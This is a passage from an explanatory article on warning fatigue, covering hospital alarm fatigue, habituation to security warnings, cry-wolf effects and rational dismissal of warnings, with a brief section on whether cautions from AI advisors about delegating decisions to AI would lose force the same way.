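# Warning fatigue: why repeated risk alerts lose force, and whether cautions from AI advisors would too

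## What warning fatigue is and how it is measured

Warning fatigue is a decline in people's response to warnings as they receive many of them. Researchers have studied it in hospitals, computer security, and disaster and war alerts, and disagree about what causes it and how large it is.

One often-told case comes from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). A doctor ordering a common antibiotic for a teenage boy did not realise that the ordering screen was in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, not in milligrams, and ordered 39 times the right dose. The doctor and then the pharmacist each got an overdose alert and clicked out of it, as the UCSF physician Robert Wachter recounts in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* A pharmacy robot dispensed the pills, and a nurse who had only ever given the drug as a liquid or through a vein handed them to the boy, according to EyeWorld,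 a magazine for eye surgeons. He swallowed them all and hours later had a seizure and stopped breathing, though he survived, as The World reported in *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016).

The two clicks seem less careless given how many alerts UCSF's staff were getting. By Wachter's count, its doctors receive 30,000 pop-up alerts a month and its pharmacists 160,000. *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer on the US government-funded patient-safety site PSNet, reports that colleagues had advised the doctor to "just ignore the alerts". This was defensible as a general rule, because most such alerts have no clinical consequence, and PSNet's editors write that clinicians should ignore those. But clinicians then ignore the critical ones as well.

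### The terms

Hospitals call the problem alarm fatigue when it involves the sounds of bedside monitors and alert fatigue when it involves messages in electronic records. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical devices, defines alarm fatigue in its *Medical electrical equipment* (2020) as occurring when frequent alarm signals desensitise the person who is meant to respond. That person may fail to perceive, recognise or act on the alarm. The IEC uses a separate term, alarm flood, for a period in which people get more alarms than they can manage appropriately, and it notes that a flood can cause fatigue. Warning fatigue is the umbrella term for these problems and their counterparts outside hospitals, whatever their cause.

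Habituation is a narrower term than warning fatigue, and it implies a cause. It is a decline in response caused by repetition of a stimulus, not by tired senses or muscles. A person who moves in beside a railway and no longer notices the trains after a month has habituated, though their hearing is as good as before. After time away, they may notice the trains again, and psychologists call this return of the response recovery. Some software designers try to prevent habituation with polymorphic warnings, which look different each time they appear.

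The cry-wolf effect is a decline in response caused by earlier warnings that proved false. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, describe how frequent false alarms gradually make staff distrust the system, until they disregard an alarm that signals a real emergency. The villagers in the fable still heard the boy but no longer believed him. The cry-wolf effect requires false warnings, whereas habituation could set in even if every warning were true.

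A warning can also be true but useless. A nonactionable alarm calls for no intervention, either because it is false or because the true condition it reports does not matter. Under the IEC's standard, an alarm is nonactionable if a panel of experts would agree that nobody needs to act within the time its priority implies. This includes alarms about conditions the nurse already knows about, so a monitor that makes no errors could still produce mostly nonactionable alarms.

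Two terms describe what people do with a warning. Adherence is doing what it advises. An override is dismissing it and going ahead.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

The outcomes of any warning system fall into four groups. A hit is a warning when danger is present, a miss is silence when danger is present, and a false alarm is a warning when there is no danger. In the fourth group, there is no danger and the system stays silent. The predictive value of a warning is the share of warnings that are hits.

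Predictive value can be very low even when the detector is good. Suppose that danger is present in 1 case in 1,000, and that a detector catches 99% of dangers and sounds in 5% of safe cases. In 100,000 cases the results are these:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 99 hits | 1 miss | 100 |
| No danger | 4,995 false alarms | 94,905 correct silences | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,094 | 94,906 | 100,000 |

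Only 99 of the 5,094 warnings are true, or about 2%. Someone who responds to all of them will find nothing wrong about 50 times for each real danger. In general, if *p* is the share of cases with danger, *h* the share of dangers that the detector catches and *f* the share of safe cases in which it sounds, then

predictive value = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Raising *h* from 99% to 100% barely changes predictive value, because safe cases vastly outnumber dangerous ones and so produce nearly all the warnings. Cutting *f* from 5% to 1% raises predictive value to about 9%. If 1 case in 10 were dangerous, 69% of the original detector's warnings would be correct. Predictive value therefore depends on how common danger is where people use the detector, as well as on the detector's accuracy.

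Pelter and Drew explain in *Harm From Alarm Fatigue* (2015) that makers of heart monitors accept many false alarms to avoid missing an important disturbance of heart rhythm. The monitors catch close to 100% of these disturbances but also sound for a great many harmless tracings. In Pelter and Drew's own study of intensive care units, 88.8% of 12,671 rhythm alarms were false, which gives a predictive value of about 11%. One patient, whose heart gave a weak electrical signal that the monitor kept misreading, accounted for 5,725 of the alarms.

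A warning that is usually false can still be worth heeding. If heeding it would avert the harm, then doing so is worthwhile whenever the predictive value multiplied by the harm exceeds the burden of responding. At a predictive value of 2%, the harm has to be more than 50 times the burden. Rechecking a dose takes a minute or so and a massive overdose can kill, so a dose alert with that predictive value would be well worth checking, even though the checks would be tedious.

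### What studies measure

Studies of warning fatigue measure one or more of attention, response time, adherence and harm. These can vary independently; for example, a pharmacist may read an alert carefully and override it, or accept it without reading it.

Attention means noticing the warning and taking it in. Researchers can test this fairly directly in the laboratory. In one experiment that Michels and colleagues describe, volunteers had to respond to real alarms and ignore false ones while doing a memory task on another screen. Evidence from working hospitals often relies on recollection alone. Kowalczyk reported in the *Boston Globe* that ten nurses who had been on duty when a patient died at Massachusetts General Hospital in 2010 did not recall hearing the beeps that marked his falling heart rate. They told investigators that constant alarms had desensitised them. Their account is plausible,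 but it doesn't show whether they failed to hear the beeps or heard them and forgot.

Response time is the interval between the warning and the action. Researchers can often take it from a machine's log, but they need to know what the log records. After a fatal collision on Washington's Metrorail in 2009, investigators at the NTSB, the US transport safety agency, found that faulty track sensors set off about 8,000 alarms a week in the control centre. The rail operator had classed these alarms as minor because there were so many, and the computer acknowledged and deleted any minor alarm that no controller had acknowledged within 60 seconds. Response times calculated from those acknowledgements alone could therefore never exceed a minute, even for alarms nobody had looked at.

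Adherence is the easiest of the four to count and the one that studies of electronic records mostly report, usually as its opposite, the override rate. The rate depends on how a study defines adherence. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) counted a reminder as accepted if the doctor clicked "accept" or opened the set of orders that the reminder highlighted. A doctor who took the advice but placed the order another way would therefore count as not accepting it.

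Few studies measure harm, the outcome people ultimately care about. A *Boston Globe* investigation attributed more than 200 deaths over five years to staff not properly heeding monitor alarms. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts. Only five looked at injuries from drugs, and all five found more injuries where doctors had overridden alerts inappropriately. This is good evidence that inappropriate overrides hurt patients, but it doesn't show how many of those overrides came from fatigue, since a doctor can also override a sound alert through haste, ignorance or misjudgement.

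### Why a high override rate does not prove fatigue

Dismissing a useless alert is correct. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, doctors overrode 46% to 96% of alerts, and reviewers who checked the charts judged 29% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. Common reasons were that the patient had tolerated the drug before or that the doctor would monitor the patient. For allergy alerts, reviewers judged at least 63% of overrides appropriate in every study that assessed them. For alerts about two drugs interacting, the share ranged from 0% in one study to 95% in another, too wide a range for an average to mean much.

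The table above shows how little an override rate reveals about whether doctors dismiss the right warnings. Two hospitals could each receive its 5,094 warnings and override 4,995 of them, a rate of 98%. Doctors at one might override only the false alarms and catch all 99 dangers, while doctors at the other, clicking at random, would dismiss about 97 of the 99.

Justified overrides can also lead to a missed danger in the same patient. Pelter and Drew discuss a man admitted with chest pain whose monitor kept sounding alarms overnight, some of them for a stopped heart. The nurse checked him several times and found him well each time. The doctor on duty examined him and was not concerned. Both concluded, correctly, that the monitor was misreading the signal. They then silenced all of his alarms, and nobody checked on him for about four hours. In the morning the nurse found him dead, probably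 of a disturbed heart rhythm that a working alarm would have caught. The nurse and doctor were right to dismiss the earlier alarms, but they made a fatal mistake in applying the same judgement to alarms that had not yet happened.

It is just as hard to tell from a log why staff did not respond to an alarm. Jämsä, Uutela and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, analysed 6,571 alarms from operating rooms in Helsinki and found that staff had silenced or acknowledged 19% of them. They suggest that staff may have missed some of the rest. But 28% of all the alarms lasted under ten seconds, and staff may have knowingly left others alone because they were busy treating the patient or thought the alarm irrelevant. These logs therefore do not support the paper's conclusion that alarm fatigue is a real and notable phenomenon in such rooms.

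Evidence of fatigue must show that the same people respond less to warnings of the same quality after receiving more of them, or that people who receive many warnings respond less than similar people who receive few. A doctor who overrides 90% of alerts on the first day at work may be stubborn or right, but cannot yet be fatigued. Ancker and colleagues note that many studies lack the records of individual doctors, or the before-and-after data, needed for such a comparison.

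Researchers have no agreed measure of alarm fatigue. Across 32 publications, Michels and colleagues list 27 measurements: 16 by questionnaire, six by observation, four by laboratory task and one by interview. None was physiological. Questionnaires record how tired of alarms people feel, and respondents often have to judge for themselves whether they have alarm fatigue. In one study that Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues (2026) cite in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. Wunderlich, Amende-Wolf and colleagues (2023) set out to supply a better instrument in *A brief questionnaire for measuring alarm fatigue in nurses and physicians* because no standard one existed. A follow-up, *Evaluating the Construct Validity of the Charité Alarm Fatigue Questionnaire*, reports no clear association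 between the number of alarms on a ward and the fatigue its staff report. It cites one hospital unit that cut its alarms substantially but whose staff felt no less fatigued.

### Four views, and the question about AI advisors

Researchers disagree about what causes warning fatigue, partly because they don't agree on how to measure it. Some hold that repetition alone dulls attention, so that even true and useful warnings lose force. Others hold that people learn from false alarms and discount a source that has often been wrong. A third view is that people receive more warnings than they have the time or concentration to sort, so they miss important ones. Sceptics argue that the effect is overstated, because much apparent fatigue is sensible dismissal and many people still heed warnings that matter.

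The UCSF overdose fits any of the first three accounts, because the hospital's alerts were repetitive, mostly useless and very numerous. The remedy depends on which account is right. Ancker and colleagues point out that hospitals should remove uninformative alerts if overload is to blame, but that retiring old alerts or making them look new may help if repetition has desensitised staff.

The same disagreement bears on warnings from AI advisors, which may become common. An intent-aligned advisor is an AI advisor that tries to do what its principal wants, where the principal is the person or organisation it works for. Suppose a company's director asks such an advisor whether to let an AI system screen job applicants, then whether to let it set salaries, and then whether to let it choose suppliers. Each is a delegation decision, a choice to hand a task or decision-making power to an AI system.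 Each may be reasonable on its own, but enough of them, made by enough people, could leave humans with little influence over what happens. This loss of influence through many small handovers, without any single takeover, is called gradual disempowerment.

An advisor that cared about what its principal wanted in the long run might therefore caution them whenever they considered delegating. The cautions would guard against gradual disempowerment only if principals heeded them, and a principal who delegates often would hear many, mostly about handovers that did no visible harm. The closest evidence on how people would respond comes from approval prompts, in which an AI agent asks a person to permit its next action. These prompts are an imperfect match because they concern a single action, while a caution about delegation would concern who makes the decisions from then on.

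## The view that repetition alone dulls attention

On this view, people stop responding to a warning simply because they have seen it many times, even if they want to heed it. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, argue that habituation is an automatic response of the nervous system, not carelessness. They point out that biologists have found it in every organism studied, from single-celled protozoa to people. Habituation lets an animal ignore harmless sights and sounds and save its energy for those that affect its survival.

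If repetition alone dulls attention, urging people to take warnings seriously would do little good, and even a few warnings a day might cause attention to decline. But some of that attention should return after a rest, or when the warning looks different.

### Theories of habituation

Groves and Thompson (1970), in *Habituation*, proposed a dual-process theory in which a repeated stimulus sets off both habituation, which weakens the response, and sensitisation, which strengthens it. The two processes develop independently in the central nervous system, and behaviour depends on how they combine. *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways* places habituation in the pathway that links the stimulus to the response, and sensitisation in a separate system that sets general arousal. In some laboratory animals, a gentle touch produces habituation,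 while a forceful touch or an electric shock produces sensitisation. So the theory does not predict that every repeated warning will fade. A painfully loud siren might make people jumpier for a while, though a small grey warning box on a screen probably would not.

The psychophysiologist Evgeny Sokolov explained the decline by proposing that the brain stores a model of the stimuli it has met and checks each new one against it. A mismatch triggers the orienting reflex, which turns attention towards whatever has changed. A user would form a mental model of a warning on first seeing it, and later rely on that model without really looking at the warning. Vance and colleagues credit this idea to the dual-process theory, but *The mechanism of dishabituation* treats Sokolov's theory as separate.

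*A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019) favours a third theory, published by the psychologist Allan Wagner in 1981, because it is exact enough to simulate. In Wagner's model, the brain represents a stimulus with many elements, each of which is inactive, active or refractory (temporarily unable to respond). In the paper's example, showing the stimulus activates 80% of the inactive elements. At each moment afterwards, 10% of the active elements become refractory and 2% of the refractory ones become inactive again. When the stimulus reappears 32 moments later, about half the elements are still refractory, so the second response peaks at about half the height of the first. After about 250 moments, almost all the elements have recovered.

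In the model, a decline can last for days because people come to expect a stimulus in the setting where it usually appears, and this expectation weakens their response. Someone who always sees a permission warning after pressing "Download" would expect it there, and might notice it more if it appeared elsewhere. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that habituation can be specific to the setting in which it took place. The name "repetition alone" therefore slightly oversimplifies the view, because the setting can matter too.

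Researchers agree much more about what habituation looks like than about what produces it. Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues quote ten properties that Rankin and colleagues listed in 2009, when they revised a list from the 1960s. These matter most for warnings:

- The response declines with repetition, often steeply at first, and then levels off.
- It recovers at least partly if the stimulus stays away for a while. After several rounds of repetition and rest, however, it declines faster or further than before.
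- The decline is greater when the stimulus is frequent or weak. A very intense stimulus may produce no noticeable decline.
- The decline can generalise, which means that it carries over to other stimuli. How far it does so depends on how closely they resemble the original.
- A different stimulus can bring back the response to the original one. Psychologists call this dishabituation, and it too weakens with repetition.

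Dishabituation is the recovery of a person's response to an old stimulus after a new one has come in between. It helps researchers tell habituation from tiredness, because a tired person's response would not recover this way. Noticing the new stimulus itself is a different effect, and it is the one a polymorphic warning relies on, since the warning is meant to attract attention by looking new.

### Evidence from brain scans

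For a long time, the evidence that people habituate to computer warnings was indirect. In *From Warning to Wallpaper*, Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2016) complained that earlier researchers had only inferred habituation or measured some related behaviour. Researchers inferred it in seven of the 11 earlier studies listed in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018). In one of the seven, 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and 56% of those who ignored it later blamed their daily exposure to warnings. Other researchers inferred habituation from low adherence to the most common browser warning, or from how few people noticed that a dialog's text had changed.

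Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, looked for this effect with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time participants saw a warning, and fell further with later showings. Responses declined less with polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance, both in the scanner and in a separate experiment that tracked computer mouse movements.

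Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, showed 22 people 20 security warnings and 20 screenshots of ordinary software six times each, mixed with another 20 screenshots that appeared only once. Activity in visual and frontal areas kept falling through all six showings, rather than dropping only at the second. Tiredness alone doesn't explain the decline, because the screenshots participants had never seen before still produced a stronger response than the repeated images in almost every area. Activity rose in parts of the default mode network, a set of regions that become more active when the mind wanders.

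Kirwan and colleagues also found that warnings produced more activity than ordinary screenshots in the anterior insula, a region that other researchers have linked to the anticipation of unpleasant events. Activity there fell with repetition for both kinds of image, but even on the sixth showing, the response to warnings was not reliably weaker than the response to an ordinary screenshot the participant had never seen.

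Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people at the same time each day for five days while tracking their eyes. Each person saw 40 warnings four times a day, among other software images. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the others appeared in four versions, which added a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. Each image stayed up for three seconds, and participants rated how severe each warning was.

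The average number of fixations, or pauses of the eye on an image, fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth, a drop of 19%. Total looking time fell less, from 2.35 seconds to 2.08. The decline is clear, but after a week of very heavy repetition participants still looked at each image for more than two of the three seconds. The 2017 report of the same scans calls the fall in attention dramatic, which seems too strong for the eye-tracking results.

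Attention partly recovered overnight. Fixations rose by an average of 0.37 between a warning's last showing on one day and its first showing on the next, slightly more than the drop from one extra showing of a fixed warning. The scans showed recovery on most mornings but not on the last. The polymorphic warnings held attention moderately better within a day, losing about 0.20 fixations with each showing, compared with 0.31 for a fixed warning. They did not recover better overnight, although the researchers had expected them to.

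### A three-week test on phones

The scans measured attention, and participants made no decisions that could put them at risk. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which students used their own Android phones. The researchers built an app store and falsely told the students that it was unconnected to them. Every weekday for three weeks, each student had to choose, install and rank three apps from a list of ten. Before each installation, the store displayed a warning that listed the permissions the app requested.

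Most of the permissions were harmless, such as setting an alarm. The four exceptions were charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time, and selling web-browsing data. The researchers told the students never to install an app that asked for any of these, and the students had to pass a quiz on them before starting. The researchers measured adherence by how often the students rejected such apps.

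Of the 134 students who began, 102 took part long enough to be included. They saw 7,248 warnings, and 2,695 of these listed a risky permission. For 55 students, the warning always had the same design, and only the listed permissions changed. The other 47 saw a polymorphic warning with 16 designs, half of them animated, and the store replaced the set of designs in use every four days.

Students who saw the fixed warning and students who saw the polymorphic warning both rejected 87% of risky apps at the start. By the end of the three weeks, the fixed-warning group rejected 55% and the polymorphic-warning group rejected 76%. They had seen fewer than five warnings a day on average, far fewer than participants saw in the scanner. This is the most important result so far for the view that repetition dulls attention, because it involves decisions and a realistic number of warnings.

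The published statistical model gives the rate of decline. It predicts the log-odds of rejection, which is the natural logarithm of the chance that a student rejects a risky app divided by the chance that they install it. For someone with the fixed warning who has already seen *n* warnings,

log-odds of rejection = 2.082 − 0.027*n*.

At the start *n* is 0, and log-odds of 2.082 correspond to odds of about 8 to 1, or an 89% chance of rejection. The students averaged 4.74 warnings on each of 15 days, or 71 in total. Each warning lowers the odds by about 2.7%, so after 71 warnings the log-odds are 2.082 − 1.917 = 0.165, which is a 54% chance. With the polymorphic warning, the model adds back 0.015 per warning, so the log-odds decline less than half as fast. If both groups start from the same point, the chance of rejection after 71 polymorphic warnings is about 77%.

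This calculation leaves out the model's recovery term, which adds 0.787 to the log-odds when a risky warning comes after a break of a day or more. With that term, the chance of rejection after 71 fixed warnings rises from 54% to about 72%, so a night's rest would undo about half of three weeks' decline. The estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error of 0.414, and is significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test. The effect may also have a simpler explanation than rest, since a student who has just begun the day's task may be more patient than one who has already rejected two apps and wants to finish.

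Differences between individual students also influenced their choices more than the number of warnings did. The model's terms for warnings, design and rest together accounted for about 10% of the variation in those choices, and including individual differences raised the figure to 35%. Some students evidently remained much more careful than others who had received the same warnings.

### Habituation to warnings never seen before

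Security warnings are fairly rare, but they resemble messages that people see often. One analysis of 40,191 Android users found that they received an average of 26 notifications a day. If habituation generalises, people could tune out a security warning the first time it appears because it looks like hundreds of messages they have already dismissed.

Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, tested this with 600 people recruited online. Participants sorted pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs, with ten seconds for each. After every picture, a notification reported their score, and they had to click "continue". The task ended when a different message appeared in place of the notification. Half the participants saw this message after the first picture, before any notifications, and half after 14 notifications.

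The message was one of four imitation Firefox warnings or a picture of a yellow duck. Two of the warnings, about sharing the user's location and installing a browser add-on, looked much like the score notification. The other two, about saving a program and opening a spreadsheet with macros (small embedded programs), looked quite different. Converted from the published odds, the shares of participants who clicked through were as follows:

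| Warning | Similar to the notification? | Clicked through when shown first | Clicked through after 14 notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share location | Yes | 25% | 46% |
| Install add-on | Yes | 25% | 39% |
| Save program | No | 3% | 3% |
| Open macros | No | 13% | 8% |

The increase is clear for the location warning but borderline for the add-on warning, where it is again significant only on a one-sided test. The other two warnings showed no reliable change, though with about 60 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a small one.

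The duck was a check for tiredness. If participants had grown tired or had learned to dismiss anything on the screen, they should have responded differently to the duck after 14 notifications. They did not, but they responded faster to the two similar warnings. The average time for the location warning fell from about 4.2 seconds to 3.1.

People responded to the warning about saving a program about half a second faster after the notifications. Vance and colleagues treat this warning as unaffected, but the published *p*-value of 0.021 would normally count as significant. Some of the speed-up in response times may therefore have had nothing to do with resemblance to the notification. As the researchers acknowledge, participants may have become absorbed in the task or learned where to click. Still, those explanations would not easily account for why only the warnings that looked like the notification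 got more clicks.

If the result holds outside the laboratory, it is a problem for software companies, which deliberately give all their messages a consistent look. It also means that showing fewer security warnings would not fully prevent people from getting used to them, as long as people keep seeing similar messages about other things.

### How far the evidence supports the view

Most of the evidence comes from young adults and one group of researchers. Participants in the five-day scans were aged 19 to 29, and the app-store users were students with an average age of 22. Only the Batman experiment had a broader group, with an average age of 36. Anderson, Jenkins, Kirwan and Vance worked on all the imaging, phone and notification experiments described here, and the 2017 and 2018 papers report the same five-day scans. Repeating the phone experiment with an independent team and older users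 would add more than another scan would.

When the brain responds less to a repeated warning, the person is not necessarily less cautious. A driver on a familiar road needs only a glance to recognise a stop sign, and still stops. Kirwan and colleagues found that activity fell for harmless screenshots as well as for warnings. Neuroscientists still disagree about why it falls. Some think the neurons that respond to an image need time to recover, while others think the brain responds less to what it expects. If the second explanation is right, lower activity could mean that the person recognised the warning with less effort. Vance and colleagues accept that someone might pay less attention to a warning and still heed it because they have already decided what to do.

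The phone experiment measured what people did but not their attention, so it could have captured habit as well as habituation. Vance and colleagues distinguish habit, a learned link between a cue and an act, from habituation, which affects whether people take in the cue at all. About two-thirds of the warnings in the app store listed only safe permissions, and accepting those was right. Students may have got used to pressing "accept" just as much as to the look of the warning. A polymorphic design could disrupt either process.

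The task also rewarded installing apps, since students got course credit and up to $40 for taking part and had to install three apps a day. Anyone who rejected a risky app had to find another and read another warning. The researchers had warned students that they could lose their credit for reviewing too many dangerous apps, but nobody faced consequences for installing one. Some of the decline could therefore reflect students taking shortcuts to finish the task. But both groups had the same task, and the group with the polymorphic warning took far fewer shortcuts. In a survey afterwards, students rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6.03 out of 7, compared with 1.97 for the safe ones. They still cared about the danger in principle, which fits the idea that many had stopped reading the warnings.

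Recovery between warnings limits how far these results apply to rarer ones. In all of these experiments, people saw warnings every day or every weekday, or many within a few minutes. Someone who sees a particular warning once a month has much longer to recover, and none of the experiments tested intervals that long. Habituation may be a much smaller problem for a householder who gets two flood warnings a year than for a nurse who hears a monitor all day.

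Finally, students may have learned that the warnings were empty, since no app ever deleted their photos or charged their credit cards. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that this cry-wolf effect could explain the decline, but reply that the polymorphic warnings were just as empty and students continued to heed them much more often. This is a good argument that the effect did not cause the 21-point gap between the groups, because the only planned difference was how the warning looked. It does not settle what caused the 11-point fall among students with the polymorphic warning, who may have habituated more slowly, lost interest in the task or stopped believing the warnings.

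## The view that people learn to discount false alarms

If people learn to discount false alarms, they treat each warning as evidence about its source and respond less when danger rarely follows. The app-store warnings may then have lost force mainly because they were false alarms.

Unlike the account based on repetition alone, this one predicts that people's response depends on what share of the warnings are true, and hardly at all on how many there have been. A few correct warnings should restore much more of that response than a night's rest or a new design would. Responding less may also be sensible, because someone who ignores a useless warning saves time and loses nothing.

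In *Cry Wolf*, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz (1984) examined how the effect varies with the pacing of warnings and the probability of the threat, and whether explaining the causes of false alarms can restore credibility. *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing note that draws on Breznitz's work, says that people respond differently to a single false alarm than to repeated ones. If they understand why an alarm was false, their response to the next one usually does not fall. This fits the idea that people are learning, since they have more reason to distrust the next siren if the last one sounded because of a faulty switch than if it sounded for a storm that turned away at the last minute.

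### How people respond to unreliable alarms

In a 1995 laboratory experiment by Getty and colleagues, people responded more slowly to an alarm when its predictive value was lower, according to LeClerc's (2014) review of such experiments in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. LeClerc also cites research on car warning systems in which drivers complied more when there were fewer false alarms.

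Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding coordination task and set off alarms while they worked. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. Most students' response rates roughly matched the share of alarms that were true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. A minority responded to nearly all or nearly none.

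Probability matching shows that people had learned how reliable the alarms were, but it is a poor way to use that knowledge. Suppose that answering an alarm costs 1 point of effort, that answering a true one earns 2 points, and that nobody can tell which alarms are true. Over 100 alarms, the net scores would be:

| Share of alarms that are true | Answer all | Match the share | Answer none |
|---|---|---|---|
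| 75% | 50 | 37.5 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | −50 | −12.5 | 0 |

Matching never does better than the better of the two extremes, answering every alarm or answering none. It might make sense if the alarm's reliability could change, because someone who answered none would never find out that it had improved. Otherwise, the minority of students who answered all or none had the better strategy, provided they chose the right one.

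### Trusting the alarm and trusting its silence

People rely on a warning system even when it isn't sounding. A nurse who trusts a heart monitor will attend to other patients while it is quiet instead of repeatedly coming back to check. Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warning systems, calls trusting an alarm's silence "reliance" and acting on an alarm "compliance".

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found in 2007 that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses appeared to reduce only reliance. One would expect false alarms to reduce only compliance. One plausible reason they also reduced reliance is that people who keep hearing false alarms come to distrust the whole system, including its indications that all is well.

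A designer usually has to accept more false alarms to get fewer misses, or the reverse. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) notes that designers typically accept false alarms to avoid misses, as the makers of heart monitors do, and do not always realise that this can create a cry-wolf effect. If a detector catches 99% of dangers but sounds so often that people heed only half its alarms, they will act on about 50% of dangers. If another detector catches only 80% but people heed 90% of its alarms, they will act on 72%.

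### When ignoring a warning is rational

The rule that made the dose alert worth checking applies to any warning. Let *q* be the chance that the warning is true, *L* the loss that heeding it would prevent if it is true, and *C* the cost of heeding it. Heeding is worthwhile when

*qL* > *C*, or equivalently when *q* > *C*/*L*.

Suppose a town pays $1,000 to salt its roads for a night, and loses $5,000 if the roads are icy and unsalted. Salting is then worthwhile when the chance of ice is above 1,000/5,000, or 20%. Over 100 nights with warnings, each with a 25% chance of ice, salting every time costs $100,000 and never salting costs about $125,000, so the town should salt even though about three in four warnings will be false. If the chance were 15%, never salting would cost about $75,000, and the town should ignore the warnings.

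In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009), a Microsoft researcher, uses similar reasoning to argue that computer users are often right to reject security advice. He compares the effort advice demands of everyone with the harm it prevents for the few who would otherwise be victims. If following advice lowers someone's yearly chance of becoming a victim by Δ*p*, and a victim loses *H*, the advice is worthwhile only if the effort it takes each year is worth less than Δ*p* × *H*.

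In one of Herley's examples, an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. Even advice that prevented every attack would save the average user only six minutes a year, or about one second a day. Following the advice for a minute a day would take about 60 times as much time as it saved.

Herley then applies the rule to phishing, in which criminals set up fake websites to steal passwords. He puts American losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online. A minimum-wage worker earned that in less than three minutes. Learning to tell a bank's web address from an imitation takes much longer, and banks usually refunded victims.

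The clearest case is the certificate warning, which a browser displays when it cannot verify a website's identity. Criminals rarely used certificates on their fake sites, so nearly all of these warnings came from legitimate sites whose certificates had expired or did not match the site's name. Herley knew of no evidence that a certificate warning had ever saved a user from harm. If *q* is practically zero, checking is not worth even a few seconds of a user's time.

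These examples support Herley's claim that security experts undervalue users' time. But judging certificate warnings by how often they are true overlooks the attacks they may deter. Herley himself suggests that criminals avoided certificates because a warning might put their victims off. If so, the warnings deterred one kind of attack even though nearly every warning users saw was false. If everyone learned to ignore the warnings, criminals could exploit that.

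Herley's calculations also concern an average user in 2009. An accountant who can authorise a company's payments has far more to lose. Much of the advice he criticises has to be followed every day. A warning that appears only when danger is unusually likely takes up less of people's time, so his argument is weaker against well-targeted warnings than against standing advice. It also does not show why users ignored the advice, because people who had stopped noticing certificate warnings through habituation would have behaved the same way.

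### Do people discount by the right amount?

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment based on the road-salting problem. The details here come from LeClerc's dissertation. The analysis covers 354 students, who managed a road-maintenance company for 60 imaginary winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night brought a $5,000 penalty.

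Most students got a temperature forecast and a recommendation from a computer aid. The aid recommended salting when the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the student's group. Some students in each of these groups also saw the chance of freezing. A control group saw only the temperature forecast.

The last two columns below show the average expected cost of the students' decisions per night, so lower is better.

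| Aid's threshold | Nights it recommended salting | False alarms | Freezes missed, out of 18 | Cost with advice only | Cost with advice and chance of freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

Students who got the most false alarms and weren't told the chance of freezing did no better than the control group. Both groups' decisions cost $1,084 a night, but these students could have cut that to about $963 by always following the aid. Its recommendations to salt were right 32% of the time, well above the 20% needed to make salting worthwhile. In an earlier version of the game, students followed the aid for an average of only three nights before abandoning it. Students do learn from false alarms in a sense, but they give up on the aid too quickly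 for that to be rational.

But the differences between the groups were modest. Lowering the aid's false-alarm ratio (the share of its recommendations that were false) from 68% to 60% saved students about $50 a night. LeClerc and Joslyn concluded that a slight reduction in false alarms did not significantly improve compliance or decisions. Students with the 20% aid also ignored much of its advice, although following it would have cost them only $920 a night.

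The aid with the 40% threshold reduced false alarms further, but it missed 11 of the 18 freezes, and its advice had essentially no influence on what students did. They may have stopped trusting its advice not to salt, which would be a loss of reliance.

Telling students the chance of freezing helped more than changing the threshold. It lowered the cost from $1,050 to $991 with the 20% aid. Students who got only the advice achieved about a fifth of the possible savings over the control group, while those who were also told the chance of freezing achieved more than half. Knowing the chance let them judge each warning individually instead of relying on the aid's record.

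The experiment is good evidence that false alarms can make people discount advice that is still worth taking. But the students risked only a few dollars of prize money and found out every night whether the aid had been right. People who get tornado warnings have much more to lose, and they get less practice at judging whether to trust them.

### Tornado warnings and casualties

The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect. The false-alarm ratio, or the share of warnings that are false, is about 75%, which makes the predictive value about 25%.

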